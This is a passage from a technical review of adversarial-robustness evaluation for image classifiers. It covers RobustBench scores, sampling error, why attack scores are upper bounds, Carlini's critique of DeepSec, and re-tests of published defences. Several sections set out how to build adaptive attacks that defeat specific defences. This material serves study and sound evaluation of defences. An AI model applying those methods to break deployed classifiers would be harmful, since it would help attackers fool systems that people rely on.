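| Network size, from WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| The loss | WideResNet-28-10 and 50 million synthetic images | 38.8% | 39.2% |

The new loss added 0.4 points, while more data added 6.9 and a larger network 3.8. The third comparison uses results from two different papers, so other settings may also have differed.

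Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed breakdown for CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used the TRADES loss throughout and replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which uses attention to relate distant parts of an image. Their two networks are ViT-B/2 and the larger ViT-L/2. An epoch is a fixed amount of training, ordinarily one pass through the training set.

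| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The original TRADES network trained for 100 epochs and kept 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues' best network uses the same type of loss and scores almost 22 points higher. The smaller transformer's accuracy varied by only 0.6 points across five values of β from 2 to 6. Changing the data had a much larger effect. The transformer kept 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained on real CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.8% when 90% of the training images were synthetic.

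The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, can also favour one network over another. Switching from SGD, the usual optimiser, to the newer Lion changed a WideResNet's robust accuracy by 0.1 points, but raised the transformer's clean accuracy from 75% to 94%. Training both networks with SGD would therefore have understated the transformer's clean accuracy, even though the optimiser was the same for both.

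Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images.

Larger networks also need more computation to classify each image. Wu and colleagues report 38.8 billion operations per image for a WideResNet-70-16 and 21.9 billion for ViT-B/2. Some entries on RobustBench combine several networks. One CIFAR-100 entry pairs a ResNet-152 with a WideResNet-70-16 and has 83.1% clean accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the leading single network. Its robust accuracy is less than a point lower. Each image must pass through both networks, so the gain requires more computation at test time as well as in training.

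### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually report clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would achieve. *VanillaBench* compares each of 186 networks from RobustBench with the best ordinary classifier on the same dataset and, where possible, with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

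| Dataset and budget | Difference from the same architecture | Networks with an exact match | Difference from the best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −7.9 | 41 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −4.0 | 9 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −14.0 | 10 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −8.5 | 30 | −17.9 |

The comparison with the same architecture is the better estimate of how much robust training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers often have newer designs. It is still imperfect, because the ordinary accuracies come from papers with different training methods, and about a quarter of the robust networks in the first row used extra data, which may hide part of the loss. For 94 networks, *VanillaBench* had to use a related architecture instead of an exact match, and the table leaves these out of the first column of differences.

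The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the ℓ∞ group has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under AutoAttack. A user who chose it over the best ordinary classifier for its robustness would lose 5.9 points of clean accuracy.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images a classifier might meet, so another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If a classifier gets a share p of n randomly chosen images right, the 95% interval is approximately

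p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a robust accuracy of 60%, this gives:

| Test images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 256 | ±6.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench uses 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet. Tests of slow defences often use far fewer. For example, Kassis and colleagues used 256 to compare attacks on DiffPure.

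These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. If the attack misses adversarial examples, the estimate overstates robustness, and a larger test set narrows the interval without correcting that error.

Two classifiers tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest. Some images are easy for both and others are hard for both, and these tell us nothing about which classifier is better. A paired test uses only the images on which they disagree. Suppose A and B face the same attack suite on the same 1,000 images:

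| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 550 | 50 |
| A wrong | 20 | 380 |

A has 60% robust accuracy and B has 57%. If we treated the results as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference of 3 points would be ±4.3, and B might well be the better classifier. With paired results, the interval depends on the number of images that only A got right, b, and the number that only B got right, c:

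(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the interval is 3.0 ± 1.6 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion, because fewer than one in 2,000 sets of 70 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 50 to 20.

With the new loss, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises from 38.83% to 39.18%, a gain of 35 images out of 10,000. By the same formula, this gain would be distinguishable from chance only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 320 images, and separately trained networks may well disagree on more. Checking this requires the result for each image, which a table of overall accuracies doesn't include.

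### Variation between training runs

To show that one training method is better than another, researchers need to train several networks with each, because the random initial weights and the order of the training images affect the result. Comparing one network from each method, even on a very large test set, can show only which of those two networks is better.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of β on CIFAR-10, the reported spread in robust accuracy was about 0.3 points for most values of β, but 1.2 at the smallest. Raising β from 4 to 5 improved accuracy by 0.4 points, hardly more than the spread. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of 0.42. Averaging five runs of each method reduces that to 0.19.

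The spread can be much larger. Rice and colleagues found that when training used extra unlabelled images, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4 points over the last five epochs, so the choice of checkpoint alone could outweigh most differences between methods. Averages can also hide failures like the one Li and colleagues found, where the same TRADES settings gave 20.3% with one seed and 10.4% with another. Reporting every run would reveal such a failure if the attack suite is strong enough to detect it.

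## Why can scores from different attack suites not be ranked directly?

Of the two TRADES networks that differed only in their random seed, the one that scored higher under PGD scored lower under AutoAttack, because PGD had missed more adversarial examples on it. The same attack can therefore miss more adversarial examples on one defence than on another. Scores are even harder to compare when each defence is tested with a different attack.

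### Why measured accuracy is an upper bound

Suppose we test a classifier on N images with an attack suite. Let T be the set of images on which no permitted change causes an error, and M the set that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. True robust accuracy is the fraction of images in T, |T|/N, and measured robust accuracy is the fraction in M, |M|/N.

1. Pick any image in T.
2. Whatever the suite does to this image, the result is a permitted change.
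3. No permitted change to an image in T causes an error, so the attack fails and the image is also in M.
4. Every image in T is therefore in M, so |T| ≤ |M| and |T|/N ≤ |M|/N.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attack searches, so it holds even if the attack is random noise. But the attack must stay within the budget, and both figures must refer to the same images. The classifier must also be deterministic, so randomised defences need a separate definition of a successful attack.

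The two figures differ by the share of images that have adversarial examples the suite didn't find. If m is measured accuracy, t is true accuracy and g is this gap, then m = t + g, and g cannot be negative. For two defences A and B,

t_A − t_B = (m_A − m_B) − (g_A − g_B)

Published scores give us the first bracket but not the second.

Suppose the paper introducing A reports 70% after a few steps of PGD, and the paper introducing B reports 57% after a long attack with several losses and many restarts. Both scores are calculated correctly. The table shows three situations that would produce them.

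| Errors missed on A | True accuracy of A | Errors missed on B | True accuracy of B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 65% | 2 points | 55% | A |
| 15 points | 55% | 2 points | 55% | neither |
| 40 points | 30% | 2 points | 55% | B |

The ranking reverses if the weak attack misses errors on over 13 more images per hundred than the strong attack does. Gaps of that size are common in the cases above. For example, the attack that thermometer encoding's designers used missed errors on at least 50 images per hundred. There is also no standard correction to subtract from a weak attack's score. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to targeted DLR lowered the score of Zhang and Xu's network by 34 points and that of the TRADES network by only two.

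Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a designer has to show that no attack works, which a list of failed attacks cannot do. They also say that if a paper claims 99% accuracy and a later attack lowers it to 80%, new papers should compare with 80%. Both figures are upper bounds on the defence's true accuracy under attack, and the lower one is closer to it.

### Combining attacks image by image

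Running more attacks lowers the upper bound only if the tester combines their results properly. For example, a defended classifier might label ten images correctly when it is not under attack. Attack 1 then causes errors on images 1 to 4, and attack 2 causes errors on images 4 to 7.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
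| Attack 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Both | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but the model classifies only images 8, 9 and 10 correctly under both, so the combined accuracy is 30%. An attacker could achieve this by running attack 1 on each image, checking the label, and running attack 2 if attack 1 fails. That procedure is an attack within the budget, so the proof applies to it and 30% is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

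Write sₐ(i) = 1 if image i survives attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. There are three obvious ways to summarise several attacks:

- per-image worst case = (1/N) Σᵢ minₐ sₐ(i)
- lowest single score = minₐ (1/N) Σᵢ sₐ(i)
- mean = the average over attacks of (1/N) Σᵢ sₐ(i)

The per-image worst case can't exceed the lowest single score, because an image classified correctly under every attack is also classified correctly under the strongest one. The lowest single score can't exceed the mean. All three are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and the per-image worst case is the tightest.

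The choice of summary can change how defences rank. Suppose attack 1 makes a second defence misclassify images 1 to 3, and attack 2 makes it misclassify images 1 to 5.

| | First defence | Second defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 60% | 70% |
| Attack 2 | 60% | 50% |
| Mean | 60% | 60% |
| Lowest single score | 60% | 50% |
| Per-image worst case | 30% | 50% |

The two defences tie on the mean, the first is ahead on the lowest single score, and the second is ahead on the per-image worst case. An attacker with both attacks would succeed on seven images against the first defence and five against the second, so the second is better under this suite. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image figure partly because it avoids conclusions such as "A is better against attack X and B is better against attack Y", which they consider useless.

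The mean has another flaw. If a tester adds a third attack that never succeeds, the first defence's mean rises from 60% to 73%, although the defence hasn't changed. The other two summaries stay the same.

Readers usually can't calculate the per-image worst case from published scores. If two attacks each leave a defence with 60% accuracy, the combined figure could be anywhere from 20%, if they succeed on entirely different images, to 60%, if they succeed on the same ones. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image result. Likewise, in Croce and Hein's tests on the three networks described earlier, the four attacks together lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point more than the best single attack. The lowest published score may therefore be a reasonable substitute for the per-image result, but only when the suite contains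 a strong attack.

### What follows from an incomplete table

A table comparing defences from two papers would have missing cells, because nobody ran either paper's attacks on the other's defence. Some conclusions are still possible.

Suppose defence A keeps 30% accuracy under FGSM, and a certificate proves that defence B keeps at least 40% on the same images at the same perturbation budget. B is more robust, because A's worst-case accuracy is at most 30% and B's is at least 40%. A stronger attack than FGSM wouldn't change this ranking, since it could only lower A's score.

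If B has no certificate, the comparison holds only for the suite used. Suppose B keeps 57% accuracy under a suite that includes the same FGSM attack and several stronger ones, where an image counts as correct only if it is classified correctly under every attack. Running the whole suite on A could not raise A's score above 30%, so B does better under this suite even though nobody has run it on A. An attack outside the suite might still reduce B's accuracy to 10%.

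| Known about A | Known about B | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 30% under FGSM | at least 40%, by proof | B has the higher true robust accuracy |
| 30% under FGSM | 57% under a suite that includes FGSM | B does better under that suite |
| 30% under FGSM | 57% under an unrelated attack | no ranking |
| 70% under FGSM | 57% under a suite that includes FGSM | no ranking |
| 70% under FGSM | at least 40%, by proof | no ranking |

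In the fourth row, A's score under the full suite could be anything up to 70%, and B's score under FGSM alone could be anything from 57% up to its clean accuracy. Either defence could therefore score higher if both were tested under the same attacks.

A defence that does badly against a weaker attacker will do at least as badly against a stronger one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 includes every change that 4/255 allows. A defence that keeps 20% accuracy under a black-box attack at 4/255 therefore keeps at most 20% against a white-box attacker at 8/255. A high score against the weaker attacker doesn't show that the defence will also do well against the stronger one. For the same reason, a user who needs at least 50% accuracy can reject a defence that scored 45% under any valid attack, but can't accept one merely because it scored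 55%.

Researchers often draw conclusions that go beyond these rules, and this can be reasonable. Scores of 30% for thermometer encoding and 46% for Mądry and colleagues' network do not strictly prove that the second is more robust, but Croce and Hein's much broader suite lowered the 46% only to 44%. Each strong attack that finds few new errors makes it less likely that a network's true robustness is far below its score. This evidence is inductive, and its weight depends on how varied the attacks were and how hard people tried to break the defence.

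### DeepSec: one platform for many defences

*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) tried to fill in all the missing cells with a platform containing 16 attacks and 13 defences. The researchers wanted to find out which attacks are hardest to resist, which defences work best, and whether combining defences works better than using one.

The code from Ling and colleagues works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and select clean images to attack.
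2. Run each attack on this undefended network and save the adversarial examples.
3. Build a defended network with each defence.
4. Give the saved examples to the defended networks and record how many they label correctly.

DEEPSEC produces a full table in which every defence faces the same examples. But *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) argues that the table cannot support the DEEPSEC paper's conclusions about defences.

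The main objection to the second step is that the attacks had access only to the undefended network, although Ling and colleagues called their setting white-box. Carlini described the analysis as "non-adaptive, black-box, zero-query, and transfer-only". Tests of Mądry and colleagues' network showed that transfer attacks can be very weak.

This weakness undermines high scores more than low ones, because a defence that fails on replayed examples really does make those errors. DeepSec's finding that most supposedly universal defences stop only some attacks could therefore still hold, but the claim that the defences were all "more or less" effective could not. According to Carlini, most of the defences in the study had no robustness against the best attacks then known.

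### Averages over attacks and threat models

Ling and colleagues also averaged each defence's scores over all attacks. On CIFAR-10, NAT, a simpler form of adversarial training, had the highest average, although it was less robust to direct attacks than Mądry and colleagues' method under every norm tested.

The average also mixed norms. Carlini explains that a figure of 60% would mean that an attacker who picks a norm at random (ℓ∞ with 50% probability, ℓ2 with 45% and ℓ0 with 5%) and then picks a random attack for that norm fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would do this. The invented figures below show how much such an average can hide.

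| | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ0 attacks | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence C | 90% | 20% | 0% | 54% |
| Defence D | 50% | 60% | 40% | 54% |

Carlini also posted the objections on the project's GitHub page, where the DeepSec team replied. Under *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (Carlini, 2019), they defended a "statistical" idea of security. They argued that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither is safe from every attack. They added that Mądry and colleagues' network is robust only within its budget, so it too fails in the worst case.

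Carlini agreed that security comes in degrees, but proposed measuring them by worst-case accuracy within a stated perturbation budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, Mądry and colleagues' network keeps about 45% accuracy and PixelDefend keeps 9%.

An average can be useful if its weights reflect how often each attack occurs in practice. A company with records of past attacks could estimate its expected losses this way, though even good records become unreliable once attackers learn which attack works and switch to it. DeepSec's weights were not based on how often attacks occur.

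### Implementation errors and missing error bars

Using one platform also meant that an error in its code could affect many results. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, DeepSec's version of FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images. Carlini re-implemented the attack and reached 66% on the same network. DeepSec reported 76% for JSMA, while the official version reached 95%. For PGD, DeepSec reported 82.4%, compared with 100% in earlier work.

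Weak attacks make a defence look too robust, but a score can also understate a defence that was re-implemented incorrectly. DeepSec's version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training used a smaller network than they recommend, mixed clean images into the training loss and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83. The resulting score is an upper bound for that network, but it does not limit what the original method can achieve, as the faulty re-implementation of stochastic activation pruning also showed.

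Ling and colleagues gave no error bars. When Carlini ran their FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation only for differences of about 19 points or more. But chance can hardly explain the gap between 30.4% and 66%, since 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average.

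On MNIST, attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than attacks with a budget of 0.2. This should have alerted the testers without any new experiment, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Mahmood and colleagues' ballot tests contained the same warning sign.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) list Carlini's objections in the published version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* and explain how they tried to avoid the same faults in their own benchmark. They used the defenders' original code and trained networks, ran attacks under several threat models, and reported curves instead of the average.

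### The 134 images

Another problem is that the percentages may describe different sets of images. The LLC attack takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC repeats this in small steps, which makes it much stronger. Yet in DeepSec's table of defences, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 61.2% accuracy under LLC and 83.7% under ILLC, so LLC appears to succeed more than twice as often.

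Carlini (2019) explains in *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly* that DeepSec tested defences only on examples that had fooled the undefended network. From 1,000 images, LLC had produced 134 such examples and ILLC had produced 1,000.

| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled the undefended network | 134 | 1,000 |
| Share of these that also fooled the defended network | 38.8% | 16.3% |
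| Number that fooled the defended network | 52 | 163 |

By count, ILLC fooled the defended network about three times as often as LLC. LLC's count of 52 is a minimum, because nobody recorded how the defended network did on its other 866 examples. Another 111 of those, about 13%, would have had to succeed for LLC to match ILLC. That seems unlikely, since they had already failed against the network they were aimed at, but the table can't rule it out.

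DeepSec replied that the table was meant to show how well defences handle successful adversarial examples. It added that a different table, in which all attacks started from the same images, correctly ranked ILLC above LLC. Carlini accepted this reading but expected people to misuse the first table because it was the only one with results for defended networks.

The paper's explanation does make some comparisons legitimate. Two defences in the LLC row faced the same 134 examples, so a reader can compare how well they resist those examples. But 61.2% is not an upper bound on accuracy over all 1,000 images, because the 134 are a selected group and the proof requires both figures to cover the same images. The average over attacks also gives LLC's 134 examples as much weight as ILLC's 1,000.

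### Is it a problem that adaptive attacks depend on skill?

In the most important reply, under *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), the DeepSec team pointed out that their paper had stated its assumption that the attacker knows the original network but is unaware of any defence. They also argued that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's knowledge and skill, and that nobody can prove a particular adaptive attack is the best.

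Carlini answered that such a serious limitation should be stated in the abstract and next to every general conclusion. A speaker at another security conference had already cited the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

The tester's skill does affect the score. One tester may find errors that another misses, so two defences tested by different people can have very different gaps between the errors found and the errors that exist. But nobody can prove that a replayed attack is the best one, any more than they can for an attack a tester designs, and the replayed attack is likely to leave a larger gap because its examples were never fitted to the defended network.

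Testing every defence on the same adversarial examples doesn't make their scores comparable, because a defence can do well simply by responding differently from the undefended network. Carlini compares this to a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it until someone rewrote the malware.

DeepSec could also have run its 16 attacks, unmodified, directly on each defended network, which requires no special skill. Carlini considers this the minimum for a white-box test. The DeepSec team said their code could do it for most defences if the user swapped one model file for another. The difficulty of designing adaptive attacks therefore doesn't justify replaying old examples.

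A tester loses nothing by trying an adaptive attack that turns out to be weak. When the tester combines results per image, the upper bound on robust accuracy moves closer to the true figure if the attack finds new errors and otherwise stays the same.

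## What happens when each defence gets an attack of its own, and is that fair?

Researchers have often designed new attacks for particular published defences, and the defences have mostly fared badly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

### What the re-tests found

Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They used each defence's own threat model, so a successful attack directly contradicted the designers' claim. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, in part. The result for one of the six, stochastic activation pruning, later needed correcting, but the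 corrected attack also succeeded.

Both defences that held up, Mądry and colleagues' method and cascade adversarial training, were forms of adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training adds adversarial examples made on one network to the training data of the next. Its designers had run a strong attack themselves and claimed only 16% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%, so the claim was accurate, but Mądry and colleagues' network keeps over 70% at the same budget.

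Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen newer defences from the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They tried to pick defences that each illustrated a different idea, and reported on every one they picked. They say that nearly all the original papers included adaptive attacks, although their case notes describe four papers without any. Designers who did try adaptive attacks often reused one that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

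The table shows eight defences from the two studies, all tested on CIFAR-10. Four are new to this report. Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the network's outputs, and ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs them. Ensemble diversity trains several networks to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. Asymmetrical adversarial training trains one detector per class. The version in the table picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and wrongly rejects 5% of clean images. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 or 0.031, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

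| Defence | Place of action | Claimed | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | input, training objective | 80% | 30% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | input, output | 57% | 43.9% |
| Error-correcting codes | output | 57% | under 5% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | training objective, output | 55% | 37% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | hidden layers | 50.0% | 0.16% |
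| Ensemble diversity | training objective | 48.4% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | input | 46% | 9% |
| ME-Net | input | 35% | 15% |

The defences lost from 13 to more than 50 points of accuracy in the re-tests, so their ranking also changed. Among the seven tested at the larger budget, ME-Net rose from last in claimed accuracy to fourth in re-tested accuracy, and k-winners-take-all fell from fifth to last.

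Adversarial training accounts for most of the accuracy that remained. The base network for mixup inference kept 42.5% without the defence, so the defence added little more than a point. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 32%, while the same kind of network kept over 40% with adversarial training alone. But ME-Net's own idea had some merit. Its classifier had never trained on adversarial examples, yet Tramèr and colleagues could not get its accuracy below 10%, even without the pixel reconstruction.

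In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences that adapt at test time, for example by optimising the input or the network's weights before each prediction. None clearly improved on fixed defences, and some weakened the network they were meant to protect. *Beware the Black-Box* applied twelve black-box attacks to each of nine defences, using the same base network where possible so that differences in score depended less on the network. Seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points compared with no defence.

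Adversarial training has the best record under attacks of this kind. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the method scales poorly to large models and that its protection doesn't carry over from one threat model to another.

### How to build an adaptive attack

Papers that break defences usually show only the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues also recorded their hypotheses and failed attempts, and their case studies follow roughly the same steps:

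1. Read the paper and the code, and look for reasons why the original tests might have missed adversarial examples.
2. Check simple explanations first, such as an attack that ran for too few steps.
3. Write a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to succeeding.
4. Choose a way to maximise it. This is usually PGD, but a query-based attack may work better if the gradients are unreliable.
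5. Use what went wrong to revise the loss or the method, and try again.

Tramèr and colleagues kept their attacks simpler than those in the original papers, because every extra component can fail and makes failures harder to diagnose. One defence, a generative classifier, computes four terms for each class and then runs a detector. Attacks on the whole system had failed even with unreasonably large budgets. The researchers found that only one of the four terms differed much between classes, and attacking that term alone lowered the classifier's accuracy below 5%. A further change let the attack evade the detector.

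Some defences don't need a new loss at all. The designers of ensemble diversity had used PGD and two very similar attacks, each with ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
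| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

The different attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the boundary between correct and incorrect labels. It was published after the defence, so the designers could not have used it. But they could have run PGD for longer, which alone would have removed most of the apparent robustness. None of the attacks in this sequence depends on how the defence works.

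### From mechanism to loss: a worked case

A defence called The Odds are Odd tries to detect adversarial images by adding noise to them. It assumes that noise barely changes the logits of a clean image but changes those of an adversarial image a great deal. Let y be the class the network predicts for image x, i another class and η random noise. The defence computes

Dᵢ(x) = [z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)] − E[z_y(x + η) − zᵢ(x + η)]

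The first bracket is the predicted class's lead over class i without noise, and the second term is its average lead with noise. If the lead shrinks by more than a set threshold for any class i, the defence rejects the image. The designers reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

Suppose the threshold is 3. These invented figures show why the usual attacks fail:

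| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Minimum-norm attack | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the wrong label ends up with an abnormally large lead over the others. A minimum-norm attack stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label back. The detector's designers had also combined PGD with EOT to find examples that survive noise, but the classifier was still overconfident on these, and the detector still caught most of them.

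A successful example therefore needs an ordinary lead and an ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues chose a clean image x_t from another class and searched for an altered image x′ with the same logits:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

If the logits of x′ match those of a clean image, x′ has the same label and the same lead over the other classes. It should also resist noise about as well, because a network's confidence is related to an image's distance from the boundary. PGD with this loss always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A version with ten sources of noise, which needs much more computation, caught 10%.

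The final attack averages the same loss over the noise:

minimise E[‖z(x′ + η) − z(x_t)‖²]

The detector caught none of these examples, although it still rejected some clean images. The designers had already used PGD and EOT, so the attack succeeded because it changed the loss.

The original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training also used an unsuitable loss, but for a different reason. The loss was the highest detector score among the wrong classes, and the attack looked for changes that raised it. Suppose "cat", the correct class, scores 5 and "dog" scores 3. A change that adds 10 to both scores raises the loss from 3 to 13, but the label is still "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the score of one wrong class minus the highest score among the other classes. They repeated this for each wrong class, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

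### Is unequal effort unfair?

The DeepSec team objects that adaptive attacks depend on the tester's skill, but these attacks also depend on how much time the tester spends. Published defences receive unequal attention. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note that the research community rarely regards breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight or more at once. They found 211 clearly distinct defence papers with public code. If published attacks cover only a few dozen defences, a high score may mean only that no outsider has tried to break the method.

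*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that defenders also carry a heavier burden of proof. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models, datasets and adapted attacks and keep its accuracy and speed. Zhang believes this discourages work on defences. In the reference lists of 16 reviews of AI security research, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. Among papers from security conferences, there were 189 on attacks and 90 on defences.

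These counts are weak evidence of whether defences for classifiers get a fair test, because they cover all of AI security, including privacy attacks and model theft. The defences in the two main re-testing studies appeared at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and in Zhang's data those conferences have slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Serban and colleagues' survey of adversarial examples cites 45 defence papers and 27 attack papers. Zhang also acknowledges that the counts reflect what reviewers chose to cite, and doesn't propose a specific change to the incentives.

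Athalye and colleagues describe the same unequal burden but consider it part of the security problem, since an attacker needs only one method that works. Carlini, Rando and colleagues are blunter, writing that "the only metric that matters for security is robustness against the strongest attack". A real attacker has no reason to spend the same effort on every system.

Tramèr and colleagues also argue against using only known attacks, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, multiplying a network's logits by 100 stops PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

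Unequal effort matters when we compare two defences, because the less thorough test has probably missed more errors. It doesn't matter when we test whether a single defence is as robust as claimed, because an adversarial example within the perturbation budget counts against the claim however long it took to find.

A re-test can also be unfair if it attacks the wrong thing, as happened with stochastic activation pruning. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this risk by using the designers' code for many of the defences and contacting the teams behind all thirteen papers before publication. Twelve replied and confirmed the results.

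### Checking whether an attack was strong enough

Testers can look for signs that an attack has failed even if they don't have a better one. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
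- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The original results for thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. Adversarial examples made on a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed the third sign in a detector for speech recognition. Its designers' attack sometimes failed even though it could change the recording without limit. A corrected attack always succeeded, and it typically needed only a slightly larger change than on an undefended system.

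Reported robustness can also be implausibly high. One defence had a reported accuracy of over 75% on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels, but changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. Its designers had not attacked the complete system. When Tramèr and colleagues did, they fooled it by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 in earlier work on an undefended network.

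Evaluators can use checklists to test for such signs routinely. The best known are the 2019 guidelines by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues. In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues extended these to defences that adapt at test time, and Maura Pintor and colleagues proposed six indicators that a program can compute during an attack. One detects when an attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that the classifier labels correctly.

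Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the results for The Odds are Odd, which their attack defeated completely. They also thought at first that the designers of asymmetrical adversarial training had done everything right.

Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more direct test in 2022, which checks an attack on a problem with a known answer:

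1. Take an image x and the defended network.
2. Pick random points close to x, and a few others at the edge of the budget.
3. Keep the network's feature layers, but replace its last layer with a new one that gives the nearby points one label and at least one of the outer points another.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network.

The tester has planted an adversarial example, so at least one now exists. If the attack can't find any, its failure on the original network is poor evidence of robustness. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it. The test can reveal a weak attack, but an attack that passes may still miss adversarial examples on the original network if they are harder to find than the planted one.

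### Would equal compute make the comparison fair?

Another option is to give every attack the same amount of computing time. Athalye and colleagues reject such limits as a measure of security. If two defences are otherwise equally robust, but an attack takes one second on the first and ten seconds on the second, the second is no more robust.

Giving every attack the same compute would also favour slow defences, because an attack could run them fewer times. By Räber and colleagues' timings, a compressor can run more than 2,400 times in the time a diffusion purifier takes to run once. Similarly, k-winners-take-all would have kept a high score under any limit well below the two million evaluations per image that its successful attack needed.

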